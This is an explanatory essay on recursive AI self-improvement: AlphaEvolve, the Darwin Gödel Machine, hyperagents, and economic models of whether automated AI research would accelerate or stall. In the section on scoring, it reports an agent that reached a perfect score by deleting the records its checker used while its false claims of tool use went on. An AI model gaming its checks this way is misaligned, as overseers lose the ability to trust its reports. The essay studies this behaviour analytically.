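*On the Limits of Recursively Self-Improving AGI*, a 2015 paper by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, lists many more possible obstacles. Some are limits in principle. Physics restricts how fast and efficiently any computer can run. Some problems, such as playing checkers, already have a perfect solution, so there is nothing left to improve. Others have no solution that any program could compute. These limits are real, but they don't show that improvement would stop near the human level.

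Rice's theorem is another limit in principle. No program can correctly determine, for every possible program, whether its behaviour has some nontrivial property, such as being intelligent. But a designer only has to judge the programs it builds, and Yampolskiy accepts that programs designed for a specific purpose can avoid the problem.

Two arguments on the list would be much more damaging if they worked. The first, from Matt Mahoney, is that the nth version of a self-improving program contains at most about log n bits more information than the first version, because anyone with the first version and the number n could recreate the nth by running the process n times. After a million generations, that is only about 20 bits. The argument applies only to programs with no outside input, and a system that runs experiments takes in new information. Even without outside input, a program can gain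 a lot of ability while adding little information. AlphaZero started with only the rules of its games and a learning method, and gained its skill through a great deal of computation.

The second argument is an attempted proof by contradiction, and it fails because what a program can do now is different from what it could do after more work. Suppose a program can't solve a certain problem, then rewrites itself and solves it. According to the argument, the rewriting was part of the solution, so the program could solve the problem all along, which contradicts the assumption. The same reasoning would imply that people can't learn to solve problems they couldn't solve before.

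The practical limits are more serious. A change that makes a system better at chess may make it worse at poker, so whether it counts as an improvement depends on which tests are used. Nobody has a good way to test intelligence above the tester's own level. Bugs that seem harmless can build up over many generations until they cause a failure. A system might also become too complex to understand itself.

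In *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, Yampolskiy (2015) also describes a self-improvement loop whose gains soon stop. An optimising compiler makes other programs run faster, and its developers can apply it to its own code. The first round might make it 20% faster and the second 3%, with no further gain after a few more. The total gain would be only about 24%, because a faster compiler still finds the same optimisations. Yampolskiy reserves "RSI" for systems that get better at getting better, and in 2015 he knew of no working example.

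### Systems that test instead of proving

Recent systems make a change, test the result and keep the versions that do well, instead of first proving that the change is an improvement. Language models make this practical because they can propose sensible changes to a large piece of code.

The main examples are AlphaEvolve, the Darwin Gödel Machine and a successor to it that *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes. AlphaZero is a useful comparison because it changes the parameters of a neural network, while the other three change readable code.

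| System | What changes | What stays fixed | What scores a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | The network's parameters | The learning algorithm | The results of games |
| AlphaEvolve | An algorithm chosen by the user | The language models, during a run | A program written by the user |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | An agent's tools and working methods | The language model and the procedure for suggesting improvements | Coding tests |
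| Hyperagents | An agent's code, including the part that makes improvements | The language model and, in the main experiments, the rule for choosing which agents to modify | Tests in coding and other fields |

The user gives AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, a working program and a scoring function. Gemini models propose edits, the system runs and scores each new version, and the better versions become starting points for more edits. In *AlphaEvolve* (2025), Novikov, Vũ and colleagues tested it on more than 50 open problems in mathematics. It matched the best known answer on about 75% of them and beat it on about 20%. It also found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers using 48 multiplications, the first improvement for that case in 56 years.

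AlphaEvolve helped to train the models it runs on by finding a better way to split up a type of matrix multiplication used in training Gemini. This made the operation 23% faster on average and cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. Because AlphaEvolve works better with better models, this is an improvement loop, but a very weak one. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, it rises by 1% in a little over three days. The reduction in engineers' time was larger, from months to days.

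AlphaEvolve also relies on people to decide what counts as a good answer. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months working out which constraints and scoring rules would lead the system to valid solutions.

The Darwin Gödel Machine is closer to the idea of a program that rewrites itself. It starts with one coding agent, made up of a language model and Python code that gives the model tools and instructions. In each round, the system picks an agent from its archive, and that agent uses records of its test results to propose a new feature, which it then adds to its own code. The system tests the new agent and adds it to the archive if it can still edit code. Even weak agents stay in the archive, because a change that lowers the score at first may lead to a better design later.

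After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of tasks on SWE-bench, a test of fixing problems in real software, up from 20%. On Polyglot, a test in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents had given themselves more precise editing tools and learned to make several attempts and choose the best. These changes also worked with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model not used during the run. With that model, the original agent solved 19% of SWE-bench tasks and the improved one solved 59.5%.

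Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the agents had become better at improving agents. In a comparison run, the original agent made all the changes, and progress soon levelled off. This suggests that the later agents were better improvers, at least in coding. But changing an agent's code is itself a coding task, so better coding skill could explain both the higher coding performance and the better improvements. The model's parameters also never changed, which limits how far this kind of improvement can go.

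Even in coding, an agent's test score doesn't always match its potential for further self-improvement, as Wang, Piękos and colleagues found in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*. Their system, which Schmidhuber helped design, judges an agent by all the agents descended from it.

### Has a system become better at improving?

The strongest evidence comes from *Hyperagents*. A hyperagent has one part that does tasks and another, the improver, that makes improvements, and it can edit both. Zhang and colleagues first let hyperagents improve themselves at predicting whether a conference had accepted a research paper and at designing rewards for training a simulated robot. They then used the resulting improver on a new job, grading solutions to Olympiad-level mathematics problems.

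For this test, they stopped the improver from changing and gave it 50 attempts to build a better grader. The result is the gain in accuracy from the starting grader to the best new one, where an accuracy of 1 means that every grade is correct.

| Improver | Median gain in 50 attempts |
|---|---|
| Original hyperagent | 0.00 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine agent with experience of the two earlier jobs | 0.00 |
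| Hyperagent with experience of the two earlier jobs | 0.63 |

When the researchers transferred only the improver, without the code for the earlier jobs, the gain was still 0.62. Most of what carried over was therefore skill at making improvements. Among other things, the hyperagents had built a memory of past attempts and a way to track which changes had worked. Unlike the compiler, they had become better at finding improvements as well as at their jobs.

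The experiment has important limits. The starting grader scored zero because it gave answers in the wrong format, so part of the gain came from fixing that. The advantage from past experience also nearly disappeared in longer runs. When hyperagents could keep editing their improvers for 200 rounds, those with earlier experience reached 0.64 and those without it reached 0.61, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. A human-designed grader scored 0.67, and the system raised this to 0.70 when it started from that design.

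Experienced hyperagents lost most of their lead over the others. If the improvers had been getting better without limit, that lead should have grown, though the test may have had little room for higher scores. Either way, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, the results don't yet establish self-accelerating improvement.

### Why the score matters so much

All these systems depend on a score, and they can only improve in ways that the score measures. AlphaEvolve needs a score that a computer can calculate, which rules out problems that require people to run experiments by hand. In the paper-review task, hyperagents scored well by matching the decisions that conferences had made. An agent with better judgement than the human reviewers would lose marks whenever the reviewers were wrong.

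A system may also raise its score without doing what its designers wanted. In a separate experiment with the Darwin Gödel Machine, Zhang and colleagues tried to stop agents from claiming to have used tools when they hadn't. One agent partly solved the problem and scored 1.67 out of 2. Another got a perfect score by removing records that the checking program relied on, but the false claims continued. The researchers had hidden the checking program from the agents, and saw more of this behaviour when they didn't.

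AlphaZero didn't have this problem because the rules of chess, shogi and Go determine who has won. The score stays correct however strong the players become, and nobody has to understand a move to see that it led to a win. Playing against itself also gave AlphaZero an opponent that improved as it did. But its learning algorithm never changed, so it became superhuman at board games without getting any better at designing AI.

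Mathematics now has some of the same advantages. A proof checker can confirm every step of a formal proof, even if no human could have found it. This partly answers Yampolskiy's worry about how to test an intelligence greater than the tester's. Genewein and colleagues mention a batch of hundreds of AI-generated mathematical manuscripts, many with proofs in Lean, a language that computers can check. But a proof checker can't determine which theorems are worth proving.

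AI research is harder to score than program speed. A computer can easily measure whether a program runs faster, but finding out whether a new training method produces a better large model may take a long and expensive training run. A method that does well in tests on small models may fail on a large one, so a self-improvement loop that relies on these tests could make steady progress on small models and little on large ones.

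Scoring also matters when models learn from data produced by other models. Suppose one sentence in a thousand in a body of text describes a rare fact. A model that reproduces those proportions perfectly has about a 37% chance of writing 1,000 sentences without mentioning the fact (0.999^1000 ≈ 0.37). If that happens, a new model trained only on those sentences can't learn the fact. Over many generations, rare material tends to disappear, and any mistakes the models make can spread.

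Keeping the original human data limits this loss, and so does filtering if the filter is reliable. When a developer keeps only proofs that pass a checker or programs that pass their tests, the checks add information the model didn't have. Genewein and colleagues suggest that data from simulations and from agents acting in the real world could ease a shortage of good training data. Such data can contain new information because the world, or a good simulation of it, determines the result of each action.

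### Does "seed AI" describe deep learning?

Yudkowsky's seed AI would improve by editing its own code, but the code that runs a trained neural network is fairly short. Most of the network's ability comes from parameters that its developers didn't write and mostly can't interpret. A language model ordinarily can't read those parameters while it runs, and reading them wouldn't show which ones to change to improve its mathematics, for example.

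The Darwin Gödel Machine rewrites itself in Yudkowsky's sense, but it changes only the Python code around the model. In principle, a similar system could rewrite the program that trains the model. Zhang and colleagues didn't attempt this because training a model requires so much computing power. Even a system that did this would change only the training program, and the training process would still set the new network's parameters. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Live-SWE-Agent, which rewrites its own tools during a task but also leaves the model unchanged.

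Yampolskiy saw a related problem with the word "self", since it isn't obvious what the "self" is if most of a system's code changes from one generation to the next. He suggested thinking of the system as trying to build a different system that is better at achieving the same goals. This describes deep learning fairly well, although the important differences between two generations may be in data and parameters as well as code.

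Seed AI is therefore a misleading picture of how today's models would improve. A model can help train a better successor without understanding its own parameters, just as human developers train models they don't fully understand, so a lack of self-understanding is a less serious obstacle than it would be for a seed AI. But each round of improvement is slower, because every new model needs its own training run. Builders also have to judge each new model mainly by testing it, since they can't read its goals or abilities from its parameters.

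## When does the loop speed up, and when does it die out?

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson's paper for the research group Forethought, *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), uses a simple example to show how a self-improvement loop can speed up or die out. In the example, one AI researcher runs on a fixed stock of chips and writes one paper a month. Two papers contain enough new ideas to double the software's efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two AI researchers.

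What happens next depends on how many papers the second doubling requires. If it requires six, the two researchers need three months to write them, and each doubling will take longer than the last if the number of papers keeps tripling. If the second doubling requires only three papers, they need a month and a half.

| Doubling | AI researchers | Papers needed, if the number triples | Months | Papers needed, if the number rises by half | Months |
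|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2nd | 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 3rd | 4 | 18 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.1 |
| 4th | 8 | 54 | 6.8 | 6.8 | 0.8 |

Whether the loop speeds up or dies out, ideas get harder to find and the number of researchers keeps growing. The dividing line is where each doubling of efficiency takes exactly twice as much work as the one before. Twice as many researchers then do that work in the same time, so efficiency grows at a steady rate.

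### Jones's equation for research

Economists describe the same contest with an equation that Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to explain long-run economic growth. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, writes it as:

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

A is the level of technology, here algorithmic efficiency, and dA/dt is how fast it rises. L is the amount of research labour, and δ is a constant that reflects how productive each researcher is.

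The exponent λ (lambda) accounts for researchers duplicating each other's work or struggling to coordinate. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is 0.6, they make progress only about 1.5 times as fast (2^0.6 ≈ 1.5).

The exponent β (beta) describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. Its effect is easier to see after dividing both sides by A, which gives the growth rate:

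growth rate of A = δ L^λ A^(−β)

If β is 0, a fixed number of researchers can keep efficiency growing by the same percentage every year. If β is 0.4, each doubling of efficiency cuts the growth rate by about a quarter for the same number of researchers. For any β above 0, growth slows unless research labour increases.

Jones attributed steady economic growth to an increase in research labour, which came from exponential population growth. Ord also describes a 1993 model by the economist Michael Kremer, in which better technology supports a larger population, which then produces better technology. Kremer found that over the past million years, the population's growth rate had been roughly proportional to its size. AI could create a similar loop, since better software lets the same chips do more research.

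### What changes when AI does the research

Suppose AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of compute, C. If their software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many of them, so L = C × A. Putting this into the equation gives:

growth rate of A = δ C^λ A^(λ−β)

Since δ and C are constant, only the last part can change the growth rate. If λ is greater than β, growth speeds up as efficiency rises. If λ is smaller, growth slows down. Researchers usually express this condition as a ratio, r = λ/β, called the returns to research effort. Progress accelerates if r is above 1, stays exponential if r is exactly 1, and dies out if r is below 1. (Ord uses the letter r for something else, the exponent 1 + λ − β, which is above 1 in the same cases.)

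If λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, then r is 1.5, and a tenfold gain in efficiency multiplies the growth rate by 10^0.2, or about 1.6. If the two values are swapped, r is 0.67, and the same gain reduces growth to about 0.63 of its former rate.

| Gain in efficiency | Growth rate if λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4 | Growth rate if λ = 0.4 and β = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 10× | 1.6× | 0.63× |
| 1,000× | 4× | 0.25× |
| 100,000× | 10× | 0.1× |

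Even with r at 1.5, efficiency has to rise 100,000-fold before growth is ten times as fast. The ratio r determines whether growth accelerates, and the difference between λ and β determines how sharply. If λ were 1.2 and β were 0.8, r would still be 1.5, but a gain of only about 300-fold would make growth ten times as fast.

In the model, any r above 1 leads to infinite efficiency at a finite date. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this to happen. A model like this can still describe a long stretch of growth before it fails because of physical limits or the time each round of research takes.

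Even if r is below 1, there could be a burst of fast progress, because a company that automated its research could suddenly have far more labour. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's chips can generate about 10 trillion tokens, or fragments of text, a day. In one set of tests, AI systems used about 500,000 tokens on research tasks with a time limit of up to eight hours, roughly a human working day. Dividing the first number by the second gives a workforce of about 20 million, which Chan and colleagues say could be ten times too high or too low. They assume that expert-level AI would cost about as much to run as today's models.

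If λ were 0.6, a thousandfold increase in labour would make progress about 63 times as fast, provided nothing else held it back. If r were below 1, progress would then gradually slow. In Eth and Davidson's example, r is 0.7 and the first doubling of software after full automation takes a month. The next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so software still becomes about 30 times better in just under a year.

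### More AI researchers or smarter ones?

In the equation L = C × A, every gain in efficiency adds more AI researchers of the same quality, so Ord describes the model as an explosion of efficiency or labour, not of intelligence. He considers it something of a lower bound, because AI systems could also work on making AI smarter, and the best plan would presumably combine the two.

In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) objects that the standard model implies enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. If adding researchers can't make up for less talent, a smarter AI system could add much more to research than extra copies of the old one.

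However, Tadepalli's own model shows that leaving out capability can also make an explosion look too likely. In his model, AI research consists of many tasks. Capability is the share of those tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is how much work a unit of compute does on them. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need humans eventually limit overall progress. If only capability improves, the same chips supply the same total amount of AI labour, spread over more and more tasks. Both have to improve fast enough for progress to accelerate, so the outcome depends on the slower one.

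These conclusions are largely compatible because they cover different periods. Ord's lower bound applies once AI can do all the research, when making AI smarter is an option in addition to making it more efficient. Tadepalli's model, in which AI never quite reaches full automation, covers the period before that. A model that includes only efficiency gains therefore probably understates what a fully automated company could do, but it overstates how easily a partly automated one could keep accelerating.

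Tadepalli measures capability using data from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR estimates the length of task, in human working time, that an AI system completes with a 50% success rate. Since 2023 that length has doubled about every 131 days. Tadepalli combines this trend with an estimate of how research work is divided between short and long tasks, and calculates that each doubling automates about 60% of the work that still needs humans. He attributes a little under half of the trend to better software, and the rest to more compute.

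Tadepalli's central estimate of the returns is 3.45 for capability but only 1.07 for efficiency, and the loop speeds up only if both are above 1. When he drew 200,000 sets of values from the plausible ranges, both were above 1 in 49% of them. Tadepalli warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion, because it depends on ranges chosen to cover the published evidence. He puts more trust in the finding that efficiency has the lower returns, which was true in 80% of the draws. The model leaves out the compute that researchers need for experiments.

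The standard model also assumes that a 1% gain in efficiency is equivalent to exactly 1% more research labour. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) instead multiply r by two elasticities. One is the percentage rise in AI capability from a 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency, and the other is the percentage rise in effective research effort from a 1% gain in capability. Progress accelerates without outside help only if the product of all three is above 1. If a 1% gain in efficiency produced only 0.5% more research effort, for example, r would have to be above 2. Their rough calculation with 2026 data puts the product below 1 for now.

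### How to estimate r from human research

Researchers don't have to wait for full automation to estimate r. When efficiency grows at a steady rate, the growth in labour must exactly offset the rising difficulty of finding ideas. In Jones's equation, this happens when λ times the growth rate of labour equals β times the growth rate of efficiency. Rearranging gives:

r = growth rate of efficiency ÷ growth rate of research effort

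For example, if efficiency doubles every six months and research effort doubles every nine months, r is 1.5. This means efficiency doubles 1.5 times whenever the total research done so far doubles.

Eth and Davidson defend this relationship by comparing it with learning curves in manufacturing. In industries such as shipbuilding and aerospace, the cost of each item tends to fall by a fixed percentage whenever total production doubles. This pattern has lasted for decades for transistors and solar panels. But research differs from production, and they admit that a different relationship might describe AI better, which could overturn their analysis.

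Thorstad's examples of falling research productivity fit a wider pattern. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) found in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* that research effort was rising substantially while research productivity fell sharply everywhere they looked. In Jones's equation, this means β is above 0, but r can still be above 1. For computer chips, dividing the 21 doublings in transistor counts by the roughly four doublings in research effort gives an r of about 5. For the whole economy, the same ratio is below 1, because output per person has grown more slowly than research effort.

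Neither number applies directly to AI software. Chan and colleagues point out that Bloom and colleagues measured research effort by spending, which covers equipment as well as people. In a software-driven explosion, labour would grow while the number of chips stayed the same, so the relevant r would be lower.

### What are the returns in AI research?

Eth and Davidson's 2025 report relied mainly on work by Epoch AI. Epoch AI found that efficiency in computer vision, where AI systems learn to recognise images, doubled about every nine months between 2012 and 2022. The median estimate of r was 1.4, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4. For older kinds of software, Epoch AI's central estimates of r were 1.1 for linear programming, a method for finding the best way to allocate resources, and 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles.

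Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill then made new estimates for Epoch AI in 2025, covering computer vision, language models and reinforcement learning. They measured research effort by the number of people publishing papers in each field. Their central estimates were between 1.2 and 1.9. Reinforcement learning had the widest 90% interval, from 0.38 to 2.71.

| Field | Estimate by | Central value of r | Interval |
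|---|---|---|---|
| Training language models | Ho and Whitfill | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 (90%) |
| Training computer vision models | Ho and Whitfill | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 (90%) |
| Running language models | Tadepalli | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 (95%) |
| Computer chess | Epoch AI | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 (95%) |

Most of the central values are above 1, but only the interval for training language models is entirely above 1. The agreement between the estimates is also weaker evidence than it seems, because much of this work uses Epoch AI's data, and Eth and Davidson co-wrote Chan and colleagues' paper. Computer chess has the best data, since chess programs have ratings at every stage of their development, while Ho and Whitfill had only an average rate of progress for the three AI fields. It's therefore a little worrying that the estimate for chess is below 1, although chess programs are not much like language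 models.

Counting authors is a poor way to measure research effort. Language models use residual connections, which draw heavily on work in computer vision, but a count of language researchers leaves out the people who did that work. Including every neighbouring field would add many people whose papers have nothing to do with language models. Either mistake affects the estimate of r only if the number of people wrongly included or left out grew at a different rate from the rest. For example, if academic research grew more slowly than research at AI companies, a count based only on the companies would make r look too low.

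The measures of progress are also flawed. The estimates for language models and computer vision measure training efficiency, but the number of AI researchers a company can run depends on how efficiently a finished model runs. Most estimates also leave out improvements made after pretraining, such as better tools and instructions for agents, which could make the estimates of r too low.

The rapid growth of compute probably has the opposite effect. Researchers could look for easy improvements at each new scale of training, and the transformer's advantage also grew with scale. With a fixed stock of chips, they would have fewer such opportunities. Eth and Davidson therefore reduced their best guess for r under constant hardware to between 0.5 and 2.

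Ho and Whitfill tried to account for compute more directly, using data on OpenAI from 2022 to 2025. The company's staff grew about 2.3-fold a year and its spending on compute about 3.7-fold. They gave compute two-thirds of the weight, based on its estimated share of the research budget, so total research effort grew about 3.2-fold a year. Over a similar period, the training efficiency of language models grew about threefold a year. The resulting estimate of r is about 0.96, just below 1.

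That value still includes the contribution of growing compute. If the chips stay fixed and only labour grows, the same weights leave a third of the returns, or about 0.32. The same correction reduces the estimates based on author counts from 1.89 to 0.63 and from 1.26 to 0.42, so the loop would die out in every case. The correction depends on how well extra AI labour can make up for a lack of experimental compute, and the evidence on that is inconclusive. Until that is known, the usual estimates of r aren't enough to tell whether the loop would speed up or die out.

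Uncertainty about algorithmic efficiency matters just as much. Tadepalli's estimate of r, 1.07, comes from efficiency growth of about 2.5× a year and staff growth of about 2.4×. If efficiency grew by only 1.6× a year, as in Gundlach's study, the same staff growth would put r at 0.55. With efficiency growth of 3× a year, r would be 1.3, and with Epoch AI's best guess of 10×, 2.7. These studies measure somewhat different things, but the differences between their estimates alone are enough to move r from well below the threshold to well above it. Tadepalli calculates that knowing the true rate of efficiency growth would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether his model produces an explosion, more than knowing all the other inputs together.

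### Could progress become ten times faster in 18 months?

Chan and colleagues use the estimates by Ho and Whitfill to calculate how quickly AI progress could accelerate after full automation. The average values across the three fields are λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, which give an r of about 1.4. The calculation then has four steps:

1. The difference between λ and β is 0.39, so each doubling of efficiency makes growth 2^0.39, or about 1.31, times as fast.
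2. Each doubling therefore takes about 76% as long as the one before.
3. Growth becomes ten times as fast after about 8.5 doublings, because 1.31^8.5 ≈ 10.
4. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, as recent estimates of training efficiency suggest, nine doublings take about 17 months.

By then, a year of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks. Chan and colleagues present this as what would happen if r stayed at its estimated level and no other bottleneck appeared. More fully, the calculation assumes that:

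- AI does all the research, and its labour grows in proportion to efficiency.
- Neither experimental compute nor data holds progress back, and new models don't have to wait for long training runs.
- The returns measured in human research, while compute was growing fast, also apply to AI research on a fixed stock of chips.
- The returns stay the same while efficiency rises more than 350-fold.
- Jones's equation still works at speeds far beyond the few per cent a year for which economists have tested it.

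The calculation assumes that the first doubling takes as long as it does with today's mostly human research. This makes the result more cautious because it leaves out any initial jump from a much larger AI workforce.

The value of λ is the weakest part of the 17-month figure. If λ is 1.40, doubling the number of researchers makes progress about 2.6 times as fast, so each researcher would have to become more productive as others join, rather than less productive because of duplicated work. Jones's equation normally limits λ to 1 or less. Ho and Whitfill acknowledge that the data are too poor to estimate λ and β separately, and hope that the ratio between them is more reliable. But the 17-month figure depends on their difference, so a reliable ratio isn't enough.

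Changing the inputs to the same formula shows how much this matters:

| Inputs | Time until progress is ten times as fast | Gain in efficiency needed |
|---|---|---|
| Chan and colleagues' values | 17 months | about 370× |
| First doubling takes 7.6 months (3× a year) | 29 months | about 370× |
| Same r, but λ = 1 | 23 months | about 3,900× |
| Same r, but λ = 0.6 | 37 months | about 1 million× |
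| r = 1.07 and λ = 1 | 91 months | more than 10^15× |

With the same r and a more realistic λ, the tenfold acceleration takes two or three years instead of a year and a half. That would still be very fast, but software alone would have to improve a millionfold rather than 370-fold, and r is less likely to stay constant over the larger improvement.

The last row shows why an r just above the threshold isn't enough. With Tadepalli's central estimate for efficiency, progress accelerates, but software would have to become more than a million billion times as efficient before progress was ten times as fast. Physical limits would almost certainly stop the acceleration first. In practice, a software-driven explosion needs r to be comfortably above 1 with the stock of chips held fixed, and existing estimates don't establish that it is.

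## Will compute, data or hard-to-automate tasks hold the loop back?

The stock of chips matters because testing new training methods takes compute. A company that automated its research might gain millions of AI researchers but no more chips, and it would have to divide the chips it had between running the researchers and testing their ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of the compute OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments and only 10% to final training runs.

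AI researchers could get more research out of the same chips by picking more promising experiments, running them on smaller models and stopping failures early. A sceptic can reply that these savings run out. Once each experiment uses as little compute as possible, the pace of research would depend on how many experiments the company can run, and each new idea would take more experiments than the last. Progress would then slow down, however many AI researchers the company had.

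### A formula for the compute bottleneck

Tom Davidson puts this objection in mathematical terms in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). He borrows a formula that economists use for labour and capital, which assumes a constant elasticity of substitution between the two:

Y = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here Y is the pace of software progress, K is compute and L is research labour, and all three start at 1. The parameter ρ (rho) describes how well one input can replace the other. If ρ is above 0, enough labour can make up for any shortage of compute. As ρ approaches 0, the formula turns into the square root of K × L, so a hundredfold increase in labour makes progress ten times as fast. If ρ is below 0, a fixed amount of compute caps the pace.

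Suppose compute stays at 1, ρ is −0.2 and labour increases tenfold:

1. L^ρ is 10^−0.2, or about 0.63, while K^ρ is still 1.
2. Half of each adds up to about 0.815.
3. The outer exponent, 1/ρ, is −5, and 0.815^−5 is about 2.8.

Ten times the labour therefore makes progress 2.8 times as fast, and a thousand times the labour makes it about 10 times as fast. As labour grows without limit, L^ρ shrinks towards zero and the pace approaches a ceiling of 0.5^−5, or 32 times the starting pace.

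| ρ | Pace with 10× labour | Pace with 1,000× labour | Pace with 100,000× labour | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.2× | 32× | 316× | none |
| −0.1 | 3.0× | 18× | 66× | 1,024× |
| −0.2 | 2.8× | 10× | 20× | 32× |
| −0.4 | 2.4× | 4.9× | 5.5× | 5.7× |
| −1 | 1.8× | 2.0× | 2.0× | 2× |

The value of ρ matters little for a tenfold increase in labour but enormously for a 100,000-fold one. Davidson reports that estimates for other parts of the economy run from −1.2 to −0.15, which implies ceilings from about 2 to about 100. Researchers at Epoch AI had used an estimate of −0.4 for US manufacturing to argue that a software-driven explosion would end before efficiency had improved tenfold.

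The ceiling also depends on the formula's equal weights for compute and labour, which mean that 1% more of either initially speeds up research by the same amount. A company already short of chips would gain more from the compute. If compute had a weight of two-thirds, as in Ho and Whitfill's calculation for OpenAI, and ρ were still −0.2, the ceiling would fall from 32 to less than 8.

### Is AI research like manufacturing?

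Davidson doubts that these estimates apply to AI research. They mostly come from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varied by a factor of about two, but an intelligence explosion would change it by several orders of magnitude. Estimates over longer periods also tend to be closer to 0. Charles Jones has suggested that firms need time to find methods that suit a new mix of inputs. Davidson thinks fast AI researchers might find them in days or weeks.

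The estimates also measure the effect of more workers, not better ones. In a survey that Davidson cites, eight AI researchers guessed how much faster AI would progress if everyone at a company were as good as its top employee instead of its median one. The median guess was six times. These are only intuitions, but if the median is right, a ceiling of 5.7 is too low.

Davidson also replies that researchers need experiments, not compute as such. When algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can train twice as many models to a given level, so the number of experiments grows along with the labour. One objection is that experiments may be informative only if they are close in size to the largest training runs, and better algorithms don't provide more experiments of that size. Davidson answers that the world's capacity for such experiments has shrunk over the past ten years, because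 the largest training runs grew much faster than the total supply of AI compute, yet algorithmic progress didn't slow down. This is good evidence against a strict limit but weaker evidence against a partial one, because the number of researchers was also growing and may have made up for the loss.

Davidson gives most weight to the argument that AI can be improved in many different ways. In his formula, research stalls if either input stops growing. But a company could run small-scale tests, design better experiments, build better tools around a finished model or use data that models generate, and only one of these has to work without much extra compute.

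He concludes that ρ probably lies between −0.2 and 0, so compute would do little to slow the early stages of an explosion but could well stop it after a few orders of magnitude. This conclusion depends heavily on his judgement, informed by conversations with AI researchers, that a ceiling below ten is implausible. He gives a 10–40% chance that effective compute could grow at least 100,000-fold in under a year without new hardware. Anson Ho of Epoch AI expects strong compute bottlenecks, but still gives software progress of that size in a year about a 15% chance, which is within the same range.

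### What AI companies' spending reveals

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to replace the manufacturing estimates with data on AI companies. They had 27 observations, each covering one year at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic or DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024.

Whitfill and Wu used companies' responses to prices to infer how easily compute can replace labour. Over that decade, compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If companies responded by using far more compute per employee, compute is probably a good substitute for labour. If they kept the ratio roughly constant, they probably need the two together. Whitfill and Wu measured this response as σ (sigma), the percentage rise in compute per employee when wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute. A σ above 1 corresponds to a ρ above 0, and a σ below 1 to a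 ρ below 0.

In their model, the value of σ determines what an explosion requires:

- If σ is above 1, it is enough for r, the returns to research effort, to be above 1.
- If σ is exactly 1, r has to stay above 1 after multiplying it by labour's share of research effort.
- If σ is below 1, ideas have to get easier to find as efficiency rises.

Whitfill and Wu consider it fairly implausible that ideas get easier to find. If that were true, a fixed number of human researchers could set off an explosion without help from AI.

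They then estimated σ in two ways and got opposite answers. When they counted all research compute, σ was 2.58, so labour could easily stand in for compute. When they instead counted the experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models, σ was −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from 0. If σ were 0, extra researchers would be useless without extra experiments.

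The answers differ because compute got cheaper, but the size of leading models grew faster than the price of compute fell. Companies spent a growing share of their money on compute as its price fell, which suggests that they were using it in place of labour. But the cost of a single experiment near the size of the largest models rose faster than wages. By that measure, companies spent a growing share on something that was becoming more expensive, which suggests that they couldn't replace it with labour.

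Neither estimate is solid. Companies rarely publish their research compute, so Whitfill and Wu assumed that it was always a third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. That assumption makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant, and they warn that this could make the estimate based on those experiments badly wrong. The other estimate, 2.58, fell to 0.89, just below the threshold, when they calculated the price of compute differently.

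Their method also assumes that companies could buy as many chips and hire as many people as they wanted at the going price. If chips were scarce, a company's compute per employee reflects what it could get rather than what it wanted. A company that finally received chips after a shortage would seem to be replacing labour with compute. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that the market isn't competitive, because Nvidia sells a large share of AI chips.

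Ho and Whitfill, in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, argue that the existing data and assumptions are less reliable than most people realise. A direct test would avoid this problem. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute. A cheaper option would be to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute or both.

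### Gains that appear only at large scale

Compute could hold the loop back even if experiments required none, because some algorithms show their full advantage only in large training runs. An earlier study estimated that language model training became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Hans Gundlach and colleagues looked for the sources of that gain by removing innovations from a small transformer and measuring how much worse it became.

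The tested innovations made the small transformer only 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM. Even with published estimates for untested changes, the total gain stayed below 100-fold. Extrapolating to the compute of leading models in 2023 raised it to about 3,360-fold. Most of the difference comes from the transformer and the better balance between model size and data, whose advantages grow with scale.

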